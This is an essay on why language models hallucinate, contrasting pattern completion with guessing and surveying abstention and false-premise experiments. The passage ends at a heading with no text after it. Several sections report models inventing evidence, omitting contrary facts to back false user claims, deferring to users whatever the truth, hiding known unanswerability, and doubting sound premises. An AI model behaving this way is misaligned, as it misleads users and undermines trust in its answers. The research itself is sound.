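# Why language models hallucinate: completing a pattern versus guessing under incomplete knowledge

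## The two kinds of hallucination and where the distinction comes from

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence. These falsehoods are called hallucinations, and they are often oddly specific. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another said it was a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context.

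Mistakes like these look alike but can have different causes. In pattern completion, the model has the information to do better but continues the pattern of the preceding text. In guessing under incomplete knowledge, the model lacks the fact or is unsure of it, and gives a specific but wrong answer. The distinction comes from a talk that John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, gave at Berkeley in April 2023. His reasons for it depend on how developers build language models.

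### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence about the quick brown fox. Training on that sentence raises the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox", then of "over" after "jumps", and so on. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, without checking whether the sentence is true.

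Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large corpus. The model learns grammar, style and many facts, but it does not reliably answer questions. Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a pretrained model may follow a question with an answer, with more questions, or with a remark on how important the question is, because all of these follow questions in real text.

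Supervised fine-tuning, also called behaviour cloning, narrows this down. Trainers collect questions and instructions with good responses, then continue training the model to predict the next token on this much smaller, better set. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually arrives only once the answer is complete, so it gives little information about which words raised or lowered it. But the score applies to the model's own answer, whereas a fine-tuning example shows what somebody else would have written.

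### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still hallucinate often. If its best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right and it states such answers without expressing doubt, about 70% of them will be wrong.

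A model's confidence in its answer to an open-ended question is hard to measure because the same answer can be written in different tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

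Training a model to predict text may produce calibration because miscalibration makes its predictions worse. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from its top answers, and pretraining tends to find adjustments that simple. To make this adjustment, the network must have some measure of its own confidence before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one of the three steps in this argument and support the other two with weaker theorems and experiments. If they are right, a pretrained model often has usable information about whether its answer is likely to be right, regardless of what it then writes.

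Abstention is the obvious use for that information. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer and treats it as a spectrum, with "I don't know" at one end and partial refusals such as "I can't answer, but I suppose..." further along. The usual method is to estimate the model's confidence and have it abstain below a set level. This can miss questions that have no answer, because the model may still be confident. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer directly, therefore also counts pointing out a problem in the question as abstention.

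### Schulman's division

Schulman had led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, as Kara Manke of UC Berkeley noted in an interview during his visit. The university's electrical engineering and computer sciences department billed his lecture as covering progress and challenges in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a good part of it was about truthfulness.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman roughly divided hallucinations into two kinds. In the first, pattern completion, the model fails to express its own uncertainty, fails to question a premise in the prompt, or continues a mistake it made earlier. In the second, the model guesses wrong.

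This account assumes that pretraining leaves the network with something like a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts. Fine-tuning then teaches it a function that looks up facts in the store and puts them into words. Schulman's example was a training question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has this fact, the example teaches it only to look the fact up and report it.

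If the picture is right, pattern completion is a fault in the function. The model has the facts but has learned the wrong way to respond, so it should help to train it on example answers that admit uncertainty, correct the question or retract an error. Such examples may even be necessary. Goldberg observes that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so some supervised examples have to come first.

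Guessing starts when a model lacks a fact, and trainers cannot see which facts a model lacks. A training example that answers a question with "I don't know" suits a model that lacks the fact but misleads one that has it. For the same reason, Schulman argued that imitating human answers can teach a model to guess. Examples can show a model how to say it doesn't know, but the model also needs a rule for when to say so, based on what it knows. Schulman looked to reinforcement learning for that rule, encouraged by signs that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least on simple questions.

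He did not think this would be easy. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and in the extreme case, a hundred lines of code contain a single error. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted only which of two answers a person would prefer. It gave no useful measure of how much better the preferred answer was, and a model would need that to learn precisely when to answer and when to abstain.

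This picture is also simplified, because facts and habits share the same network. A commenter under Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning all of the weights changes the model's stored knowledge as well as the function that operates on it. If so, fine-tuning examples could also fill gaps in that knowledge, and the two kinds of error would be less distinct than Schulman suggested.

### Four invented cases

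Here, a model "knows" something only in the sense that its network holds the information in a form that some prompt would bring out.

Suppose a user asks when the imaginary village of Harrow Fen opened its library. The model's training data contained nothing about it, so its probabilities are spread thinly over a century of dates. That spread is a sign that the model lacks the answer, but a year normally follows such a question, so it writes "1894". It should have written "I don't know", perhaps adding that the county archive might have the date.

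Another user asks why Beethoven left the choir out of his Ninth Symphony. The model would describe the choral finale correctly if asked about it directly. But because the user asked why, the model supplies a reason, writing a paragraph on Beethoven's faith in purely instrumental music. A good answer begins by saying that the Ninth does have a choir.

In a third conversation, the model has already said that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When the user asks where the federal parliament meets, the model answers "in Sydney", though in a new conversation it would have answered "in Canberra". The model should answer "in Canberra" and correct its earlier mistake.

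The last user asks for the birth month of a minor novelist and adds that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. The training text gave the date once, in an obituary, and from it the model learned only to give March a slightly higher probability than other months. The model answers "March", but the novelist was born in October, and no rewording of the question will get the model to give the correct month. The model would have done better to abstain or to label March as a guess.

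The library and the novelist are hard to tell apart because the model lacks the fact in both cases. They differ in how the model responds when it is explicitly allowed to abstain. If that permission changes "1894" to "I don't know", the model was completing a pattern. If the answer stays the same, it looks more like a guess. Real cases can be harder to classify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, with instructions to give the day and month only if the date was known. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. The prompt allowed it to abstain but also specified a format that only a date would fit.

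### Sorting errors by what they contradict

An older division, which developed around tasks such as summarising a given text, classifies hallucinations by their relation to that text rather than by their cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out its standard form. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved when the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination cannot be checked against the source, so it may be true. A summary might add, for instance, that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions.

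Chatbots often answer without a source text, so later authors adapted the terms. Kalai and colleagues (2025) call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data alone. After the 2024 Paris games, a model whose training ended in 2023 might still name Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. *HalluLens* treats that outdated answer as a factuality problem rather than a hallucination.

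This distinction is useful for checking answers, because it identifies which text to check them against, but it is less useful for repairing a model. All four invented answers above are extrinsic, since they contradict facts about the world but agree with the conversation so far. Yet to fix the Beethoven answer, the model needs to learn a different habit, while to fix the novelist's birthday, it needs to learn the missing fact or abstain.

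Schulman's division doesn't cover every error either. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, which is an intrinsic error under the older scheme. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to a poor fit between model and task, because the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step reached the right answer, 1. The error probably doesn't come from a missing fact, and it isn't clearly the result of a bad habit, so it doesn't fit easily into either of Schulman's categories.

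### What the evidence has to settle

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that there is only one kind of hallucination. In pretraining, a model guesses the next token and is rewarded for lucky guesses, with no extra penalty for wrong ones, so it learns to always guess. This explanation fits the library and novelist examples well, but it fits the Beethoven and Canberra examples less well, because there the model has a better answer available and does not give it.

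Later researchers have also sorted hallucinations by cause. *HACK* (2025) separates whether the model has the knowledge from how certain it is, which allows for cases where a model knows the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turned the idea into a test by asking a model each question again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and several settings for how randomly it picks its words. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the people who say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark even though they know it was Noah. If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, the error is a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

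The match with Schulman is close but imperfect. His first form of pattern completion, the library case, would no longer be counted by Kim and colleagues once one of their instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". Their test may also overstate what the model knows. On a typical question classed as a semantic illusion, only about 17% of the paraphrases drew the right answer from one model and 13% from another, roughly what random choice among six to eight candidates would achieve, so some of those illusions may be lucky guesses. The test may also understate what the model knows, since a question classed as a confabulation may have been answered correctly under a paraphrase that nobody tried.

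Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This supports Schulman's ordering, in which guessing is the harder failure, but they counted a repair only when a wrong answer became a right one. When the model doesn't have the fact, that requires new knowledge, from further training or a search. Abstaining would also have prevented the falsehood, and it requires only that the model act on its own uncertainty, which the calibration results suggest is often available.

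## Prompting experiments: does the model treat "I don't know" as an allowed answer?

In most written text, an answer follows a question. Textbooks and quiz books rarely print a question without one, and people who can't answer a question on a web forum usually don't reply. A model trained on such text may therefore answer by default, as in the village library example. Later training can strengthen this tendency, because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

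If that habit is the only fault, explicit permission to say "I don't know" should remove these errors but not guesses such as the one about the novelist's birth month. Right answers should also remain, because a model that has learned the fact can answer without using that option.

Prompting experiments need to count right answers as well as hallucinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that a model can lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers fewer than 5% correctly, compared with 72%.

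### Telling the model it may abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked three models factual questions, many of them on little-known subjects. One prompt only asked for an answer, and another told the model to respond "I don't know" when uncertain. Whenever a model abstained, they also made it give its best guess, to find out whether abstaining had prevented an error or lost a right answer. Their results per 100 questions are as follows.

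| Model | Wrong answers, plain prompt | Wrong answers, with permission | Right answers, plain prompt | Right answers, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52 | 6 | 45 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 23 | 56 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

Allowing GPT-5 mini to answer "I don't know" removed most of its errors but also halved the number of right answers. Judging by the models' best guesses, GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. For Gemini, the figures were 47% and 16%. Both models abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong, but they also withheld some right answers and still gave some wrong ones. Llama abstained on almost every question.

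When permitted to say "I don't know", Llama stopped giving wrong answers, but it also stopped giving right ones. The instruction therefore seems only to have changed the expected reply from a specific answer to "I don't know". This is a problem for the simple prediction, which would count all the wrong answers as pattern completion. The number of errors that permission removes may depend more on how readily a model answers at all than on why it was wrong.

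Llama did have some usable information about its own reliability. Zong and colleagues also tried a fuller prompt that asked for a confidence score, stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, Llama answered 45% of the questions. It abstained on 69% of those it would have got wrong and only about 20% of those it would have got right. The confidence score seems to matter a good deal. Removing it from GPT-5 mini's prompt cut the share of questions answered from 56% to 25%, and the abstentions matched the errors less well.

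*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered almost every question, even on very hard exams, when they were allowed to abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned zero, and a wrong answer carried an announced penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than about 91% sure. On one of the hard exams, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more, and its choice to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding changed almost nothing.

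GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% of the questions in one experiment and almost never in the other. The questions may explain part of the difference, since a model can reason its way to some answer on an exam problem but can't do much reasoning about an obscure fact. Stating a larger penalty in the prompt also seems to be a weak way to get a model to abstain, since Zong and colleagues found GPT-5 mini far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for being wrong.

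Some experiments have threatened consequences much worse than lost points. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) included a prompt with the warning that the model's mistakes would get the user imprisoned and fined, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used nearly the same wording for questions about images. If a model abstains more under such a prompt, it is hard to tell whether the permission to abstain or the threat caused the change.

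### Taking the right answer away

Nobody can be sure beforehand that a model knows an obscure fact. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, reduced this doubt by using ten-option mathematics questions and keeping, for each model, only those it answered correctly in all of several runs. They then deleted the correct option and let the model either pick one of the others and lose points, or reply "ABSTAIN". A model that can work out the answer should notice that the answer is missing from the list.

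The experiment compared three instructions. One gave only the scoring rule, another drew attention to uncertainty, and the most explicit told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31% of the time with the scoring rule alone, 33% with the uncertainty wording and 9% with the explicit instruction. For GPT-5 mini the rates were 24%, 22% and 13%, and for the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano they were 76%, 65% and 46%. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference.

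This is the best evidence from these experiments that pattern completion is real. The models had solved the same problems repeatedly, yet they still picked an option because the format called for one. The results also show that permission to abstain has to address the specific mistake. Telling a model to abstain when unsure doesn't help much if it has high confidence in an answer that isn't on the list. Even when the instruction described the situation exactly, every model still picked some wrong options.

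It is still unclear what the models knew. A model can find the correct option by comparing the candidates and choosing the least bad one, and a model that does this may not know enough to reject the others. This is less likely in mathematics, where a model can derive the answer first, than in subjects that depend on recall. In a smaller test on mixed subjects, where questions originally had four options, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 42% of the time despite the explicit instruction.

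The wording of the option that lets a model avoid guessing also matters. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions after replacing the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Choosing any of these avoids a wrong diagnosis, but on difficult clinical cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

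When Guo and colleagues offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above", the models chose it on only 5% to 9% of questions on average, depending on the question set, and picked wrong answers on 52% to 71%. Several models gave more wrong answers once "I don't know" was on the list. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the clinical cases but fell by 2 points on questions from a licensing exam. It answered only 400 questions from each set, so changes this small could be due to chance.

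Exam papers often include "None of the above" but hardly ever "I don't know", so pattern completion would predict the models' preference for the first over the second. Guo and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation and suspect that models avoid replies that give up authority. Their experiment can't really distinguish between these explanations, because replies that give up authority are also rare in exam papers.

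### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions leave out a fact needed to answer them, and no amount of stored knowledge would help. In one example from *AbstentionBench*, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta assembled the benchmark from 20 datasets. It contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, mixed with others that models should answer. The best model they tested, Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions that called for it. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of them with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

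Kirichenko and colleagues then used a system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's question, to tell the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was vague or made incorrect assumptions. Abstention rose, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate did not fall much. That suggests the model lost fewer right answers than Zong and colleagues found with obscure facts, perhaps because a weight missing from the prompt is easier to spot than a gap in the model's own knowledge. But besides permitting abstention, this system prompt described the kinds of question that deserve it.

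Surprisingly, Kirichenko's team found that two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, abstained less often than the ordinary models they were built from. A version of DeepSeek R1 abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. The other, s1.1, abstained on 43%, against 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Both reasoning models did better than the original models on the answerable questions. Their working often contained expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

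Doubt in the working followed by a confident answer looks very much like pattern completion. Reasoning models don't all do this to the same degree, since OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66%. Later work has found similar problems in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions, even though they identified the missing information early in their working. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. The models abstained 41% of the time when the requested object wasn't in the picture, but only 2.6% when the instruction could have meant more than one object. Across the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to less abstention.

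*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes reasoning models that can detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report this. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use measurements inside the network to argue that this kind of error is a failure of control rather than knowledge.

### Imitating someone who knows

The birthday test by Kalai and colleagues is a small counterexample to the idea that permission to say "I don't know" is enough to stop a model from guessing. The prompt included the words "if you know", but DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. If the model had strongly favoured one wrong date, it would probably have repeated it. The scatter suggests that it had almost no information about the date, as with the village library. Permission should have worked in that case. The same phrase also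 failed with the letter-counting question, to which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI gave answers as high as 7.

One birthday is weak evidence, and the required format may have caused the result. A page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), gives a more general explanation for why "if you know" might fail, using the example of a legal brief. Real lawyers cite real cases and never write in a brief that they don't know the case law. So when a model doesn't know the precedents, a brief with invented citations looks more like a real one than a brief that admits ignorance.

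According to *If Anyone Builds It*, when a user tells the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, the model does something like playing a lawyer who would admit ignorance. But that lawyer knows the cases, so he never has to. On this view, an "I don't know" from a model would also be part of a role, and would not necessarily report a gap in the model's own knowledge. A footnote gives a more modest version of the claim, which is that training reinforces text that resembles a real lawyer's, and nobody knows what machinery this produces inside the network.

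This explanation fits the birthday test, and it could also fit Llama's blanket abstention if that prompt led the model to play somebody who knows nothing. But being able to choose a role to suit almost any result is a weakness. Testing the idea requires questions on which the role and the model's own knowledge would lead to different replies.

The forced guesses in *I-CALM* give some evidence that abstentions reflect gaps in a model's own knowledge, since GPT-5 mini and Gemini abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong. But imitating people could produce the same result, because people and models are both less likely to give the right birthplace for an obscure footballer than for a famous one. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever a subject sounded obscure would abstain on roughly the right questions without using any information about itself. When Zong and colleagues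 looked separately at the most and least popular thirds of the subjects, their fuller prompt improved the choice of which questions to abstain on in both. That counts somewhat against the obscurity explanation, although subjects within each third still differ in fame.

A cleaner experiment would use invented people. Researchers could train a model on the birthdays of half of them and the professions of the other half, so that all the names were equally familiar, and then ask for everyone's birthday, allowing "I don't know" as an answer. A human character that the model might imitate would have no reason to know only the first half's birthdays. So if the model gave the birthdays it had learned and abstained on the rest, its abstentions would reflect gaps in its own knowledge. If it abstained equally often on both halves, or made up dates for the second half, the imitation explanation would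 be more plausible.

Without that kind of control over what the model has learned, a changed answer doesn't show whether the model knew the right one. If a model that answered "1894" switches to "I don't know" when allowed to, it may have had no date for the library, or it may have had the right date and withheld it, as GPT-5 mini did with about half of its right answers. Making the model guess afterwards helps, but as with the paraphrases that Kim, Gal and colleagues used, it can still answer correctly by luck or incorrectly despite having learned the date.

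## Prompting experiments: questions that rest on a false premise

### Why a false premise gets through

The question "Why did Beethoven leave the choir out of his Ninth Symphony?" falsely assumes that he left it out. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Negating a sentence usually leaves its presuppositions in place. "Beethoven regretted leaving out the choir" and "Beethoven didn't regret leaving out the choir" contradict each other about his feelings, but both imply that he left it out. Answering yes or no to "Did Beethoven regret leaving out the choir?" therefore leaves the premise unchallenged. To reject the premise, a listener has to address it directly instead of answering the question.

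People seldom question what a speaker takes for granted, and they are usually right not to. If a colleague explains that she is late because her sister's car broke down, nobody asks her to prove that she has a sister. Her listeners accept that she does, which linguists call accommodation. People balance accommodation with epistemic vigilance, the mental checks they apply to what others tell them. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), an essay on why AI fools people without lying, describes these checks as a search for reasons to doubt. If people find none, they provisionally accept what they hear.

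*Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the same two ideas to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On this view, a model that answers the Beethoven question is acting as a cooperative listener would, even though a well-informed listener would have objected to the premise.

A model could pick up this habit from human writing, where a reason usually follows a "why" question because people mostly ask why about things that really happened. To correct the Beethoven question, the model has to open with the correction, even though "Beethoven left out the choir because" is a likely opening. If it starts giving a reason instead, the rest of the answer tends to stay consistent with that start, which is a form of snowballing. The direct question "Does the Ninth Symphony have a choir?" is easier because it asks about the choir itself,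 and "yes" and "no" are both normal replies.

According to *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025), early test sets used premises that anyone could reject, such as the question in FalseQA (2023) about how many eyes the sun has, and newer models handle those easily. CREPE and (QA)², also from 2023, took real questions from a Reddit forum and a search engine, where false premises are harder to spot.

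### Putting the same claim more firmly

If accommodation causes these errors, a model should go along with a false claim more often when the user seems surer of it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Most came from a game in which players wrote deliberately tricky claims about Wikipedia articles.

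The researchers put each claim to six models in five ways. One of the false claims is that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. In the neutral version, the user asks the model to verify this. In the mild version, the user has heard it and would like to know more. In the firm version, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the fourth version, the user requests an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth, the user demands a report confirming it. Another model labelled each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of about 400 answers.

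Each model answered with its step-by-step reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning on, the models still failed to reject 26% to 42% of false claims across the five versions, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report. These figures count noncommittal answers as failures. The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected with reasoning on.

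| Model | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Article requested | Report demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 77.9% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

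The two columns on the right are hard to interpret. When a user tells an assistant to compile a report confirming a claim, a model that complies may just be following the instruction. People often write one-sided essays on request without believing them. Such a report could still misinform its reader, but it is weak evidence of whether the model noticed the false premise. Even the firm version asks for supporting evidence.

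The mild version is a cleaner test because the user only wants to hear more. The models rejected a share of false claims 5 to 10 points lower than in the neutral version. Apart from chance variation between answers, at least that share of the claims must be ones that the model rejected when asked neutrally but not when the user leaned towards them. Those errors fit the definition of pattern completion well, since the model gave the better answer to a different prompt, but they are far fewer than the headline figures suggest. The models also failed to reject 15% to 21% of false claims when asked neutrally, and those failures look more like gaps in knowledge.

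The same mild wording raised the models' agreement with true claims by 4 to 11 points, about as much as it lowered their accuracy on false ones. The models therefore moved towards the user's view whether it was right or wrong. This may be a habit of agreeing with users, or it may be a sensible use of evidence by a model that is unsure, because people who say they have heard something are often right. Roughly half of the claims in this experiment were false, so the deference made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which went from 81.2% to 80.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If most claims were true, the same deference would produce more right answers.

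Reasoning seems to have made some models more sceptical as well as better informed. Qwen 3 8B rejected 67% of false claims with reasoning and 55% without it, but its agreement with true claims dropped from 77% to 70%. Only GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly improved on both true and false claims. Reasoning models also took sides more often. On claims that the fact-checkers had rated partly true and partly false, GPT-OSS 20B gave a suitably neutral answer 26% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it.

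Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported a false claim, along with the reasoning that GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had produced for each. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases, and more often when the user was more insistent. In 82% of those uncertain cases, the model made small mistakes while gathering evidence for the claim, then built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of the failures, the model selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the facts it had. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

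A model can only leave out contrary evidence if it has some, so ignorance doesn't explain all of that 43%. Sathyanathan and colleagues call the behaviour deceptive. That may be too strong, because half of the 240 answers replied to requests for writing that supported the claim, and such writing is normally one-sided. The uncertain cases are more ambiguous, because a model that doubts a claim, looks for support and gets the details wrong is partly following the user's lead and partly guessing.

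Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest two causes. Training may have taught models that users want agreement, and reasoning models in particular learn to finish with a single definite answer. They add that a model working on a mathematics problem can often notice a wrong step and go back, but it has far fewer signs to alert it to a mistaken fact.

### Catching false premises by doubting true ones

Making a model reject more false premises is easy. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for doing this and measured how each one handled questions with nothing wrong in them. Some methods add an instruction to look for errors in the question. Others have the model first decide whether the question contains a false assumption, then answer accordingly. A third approach, which goes back to the 2021 paper *Which Linguist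 Invented the Lightbulb?*, has the model list the question's assumptions, check each one, and then reply.

Each response received a score from 1 to 5. A response to a false-premise question earned a 5 if it clearly identified the false premise and explained the error. A response to a sound question earned a 5 if it answered the question without casting doubt on the premise.

Across nearly all the models, methods and question sets tested, better handling of false premises came with worse handling of true ones. Gemini 3 Flash's results on Cancer-Myth, a set of patients' questions based on common myths about cancer, are typical. When it answered normally, it earned full marks on 29 of 100 false-premise questions and on all 100 sound ones. When it first had to decide whether the question contained a false assumption, it earned full marks on 92 of the false-premise questions but only 5 of the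 sound ones. When it also had passages to consult, it earned full marks on 48 of the false-premise questions and 70 of the sound ones.

Excessive doubt makes a model less useful. *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, a commentary on this habit, gives the example of a user who has a diagnosis and wants to know what follows from it. The model keeps questioning whether there was a diagnosis, so it works on a different problem from the user's.

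Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the step where the model checks each premise. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the premises one at a time and asked whether each was true or false. Besides Cancer-Myth, they used Syn-QA², a set of paired sound and unsound questions made by swapping names in a database. One unsound question is in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

| What the model could use | Cancer-Myth: false premises judged false | Cancer-Myth: true premises judged true | Syn-QA²: false premises judged false | Syn-QA²: true premises judged true |
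|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Its own knowledge, with reasoning | 98% | 22% | 92% | 72% |
| All the passages collected | 98% | 25% | 95% | 66% |
| Web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |

A checker that called every premise false would score 100% on false premises and 0% on true ones. Gemini came close to that on Cancer-Myth, where it called 93% of the false premises false but also 67% of the true ones.

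This matters for the argument that a model accepts premises it can recognize as false. Gemini rejected 93% of the false cancer premises when asked about them directly, but fully corrected only 29% of the questions built on them. The gap between those figures overstates how often it accepted a premise it could recognize as false. It also rejected two-thirds of the true premises, so much of the 93% must come from a tendency to say "false". Syn-QA² provides better evidence. Gemini distinguished true premises from false ones fairly well there, and it fully corrected 76% of the false-premise questions when answering in the ordinary way. The remaining gap, between 92% and 76%, is a more believable measure of accommodation.

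The checking prompt may have caused some of the wrong rejections. It told the model to reply with one word, "true" or "false", so the model had no way to report that it couldn't verify a premise. Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject what they cannot prove, but the prompt required a verdict, much as the date format did in the birthday test. Questions in Cancer-Myth can also include private details, such as a nephew's diagnosis, which medical knowledge could not confirm.

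Extra documents did not reliably help Gemini. With all the collected passages, it accepted fewer true premises on both question sets. Web search helped slightly on Syn-QA², but the wording of a question can bias the results. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) compared pairs of queries about 28 medical procedures, such as why a hysterectomy is dangerous and why it is safe. The systems retrieved significantly different sources for the two wordings, which reinforced the assumption in each query. Even where the sources overlapped, the systems used different parts of them. A model that searches for a premise using the user's wording may therefore find support for it whether or not it is true.

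The trade-off may be less steep than the worst results suggest. Wang and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions and kept the versions that scored best on sample questions. When the samples included both sound and false-premise questions, and the model had no documents, Gemini's full marks on Cancer-Myth rose from 29 to 50 on the false-premise questions and fell only from 100 to 96 on the sound ones. When the samples had only false-premise questions, the scoring didn't penalize instructions that led the model to challenge sound ones, and full marks on the sound questions dropped to 21.

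Training may do more than prompting. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained a small model on questions about images, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. After training, the model was right 86% of the time when it judged a premise false, up from 84%, and 75% of the time when it judged a premise true, up from 71%. These gains are modest and may not carry over to questions from real users, because the same automatic procedure produced the training and test questions. Still, a greater tendency to doubt premises would not by itself explain why both figures rose.

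### How many real questions have a false premise?

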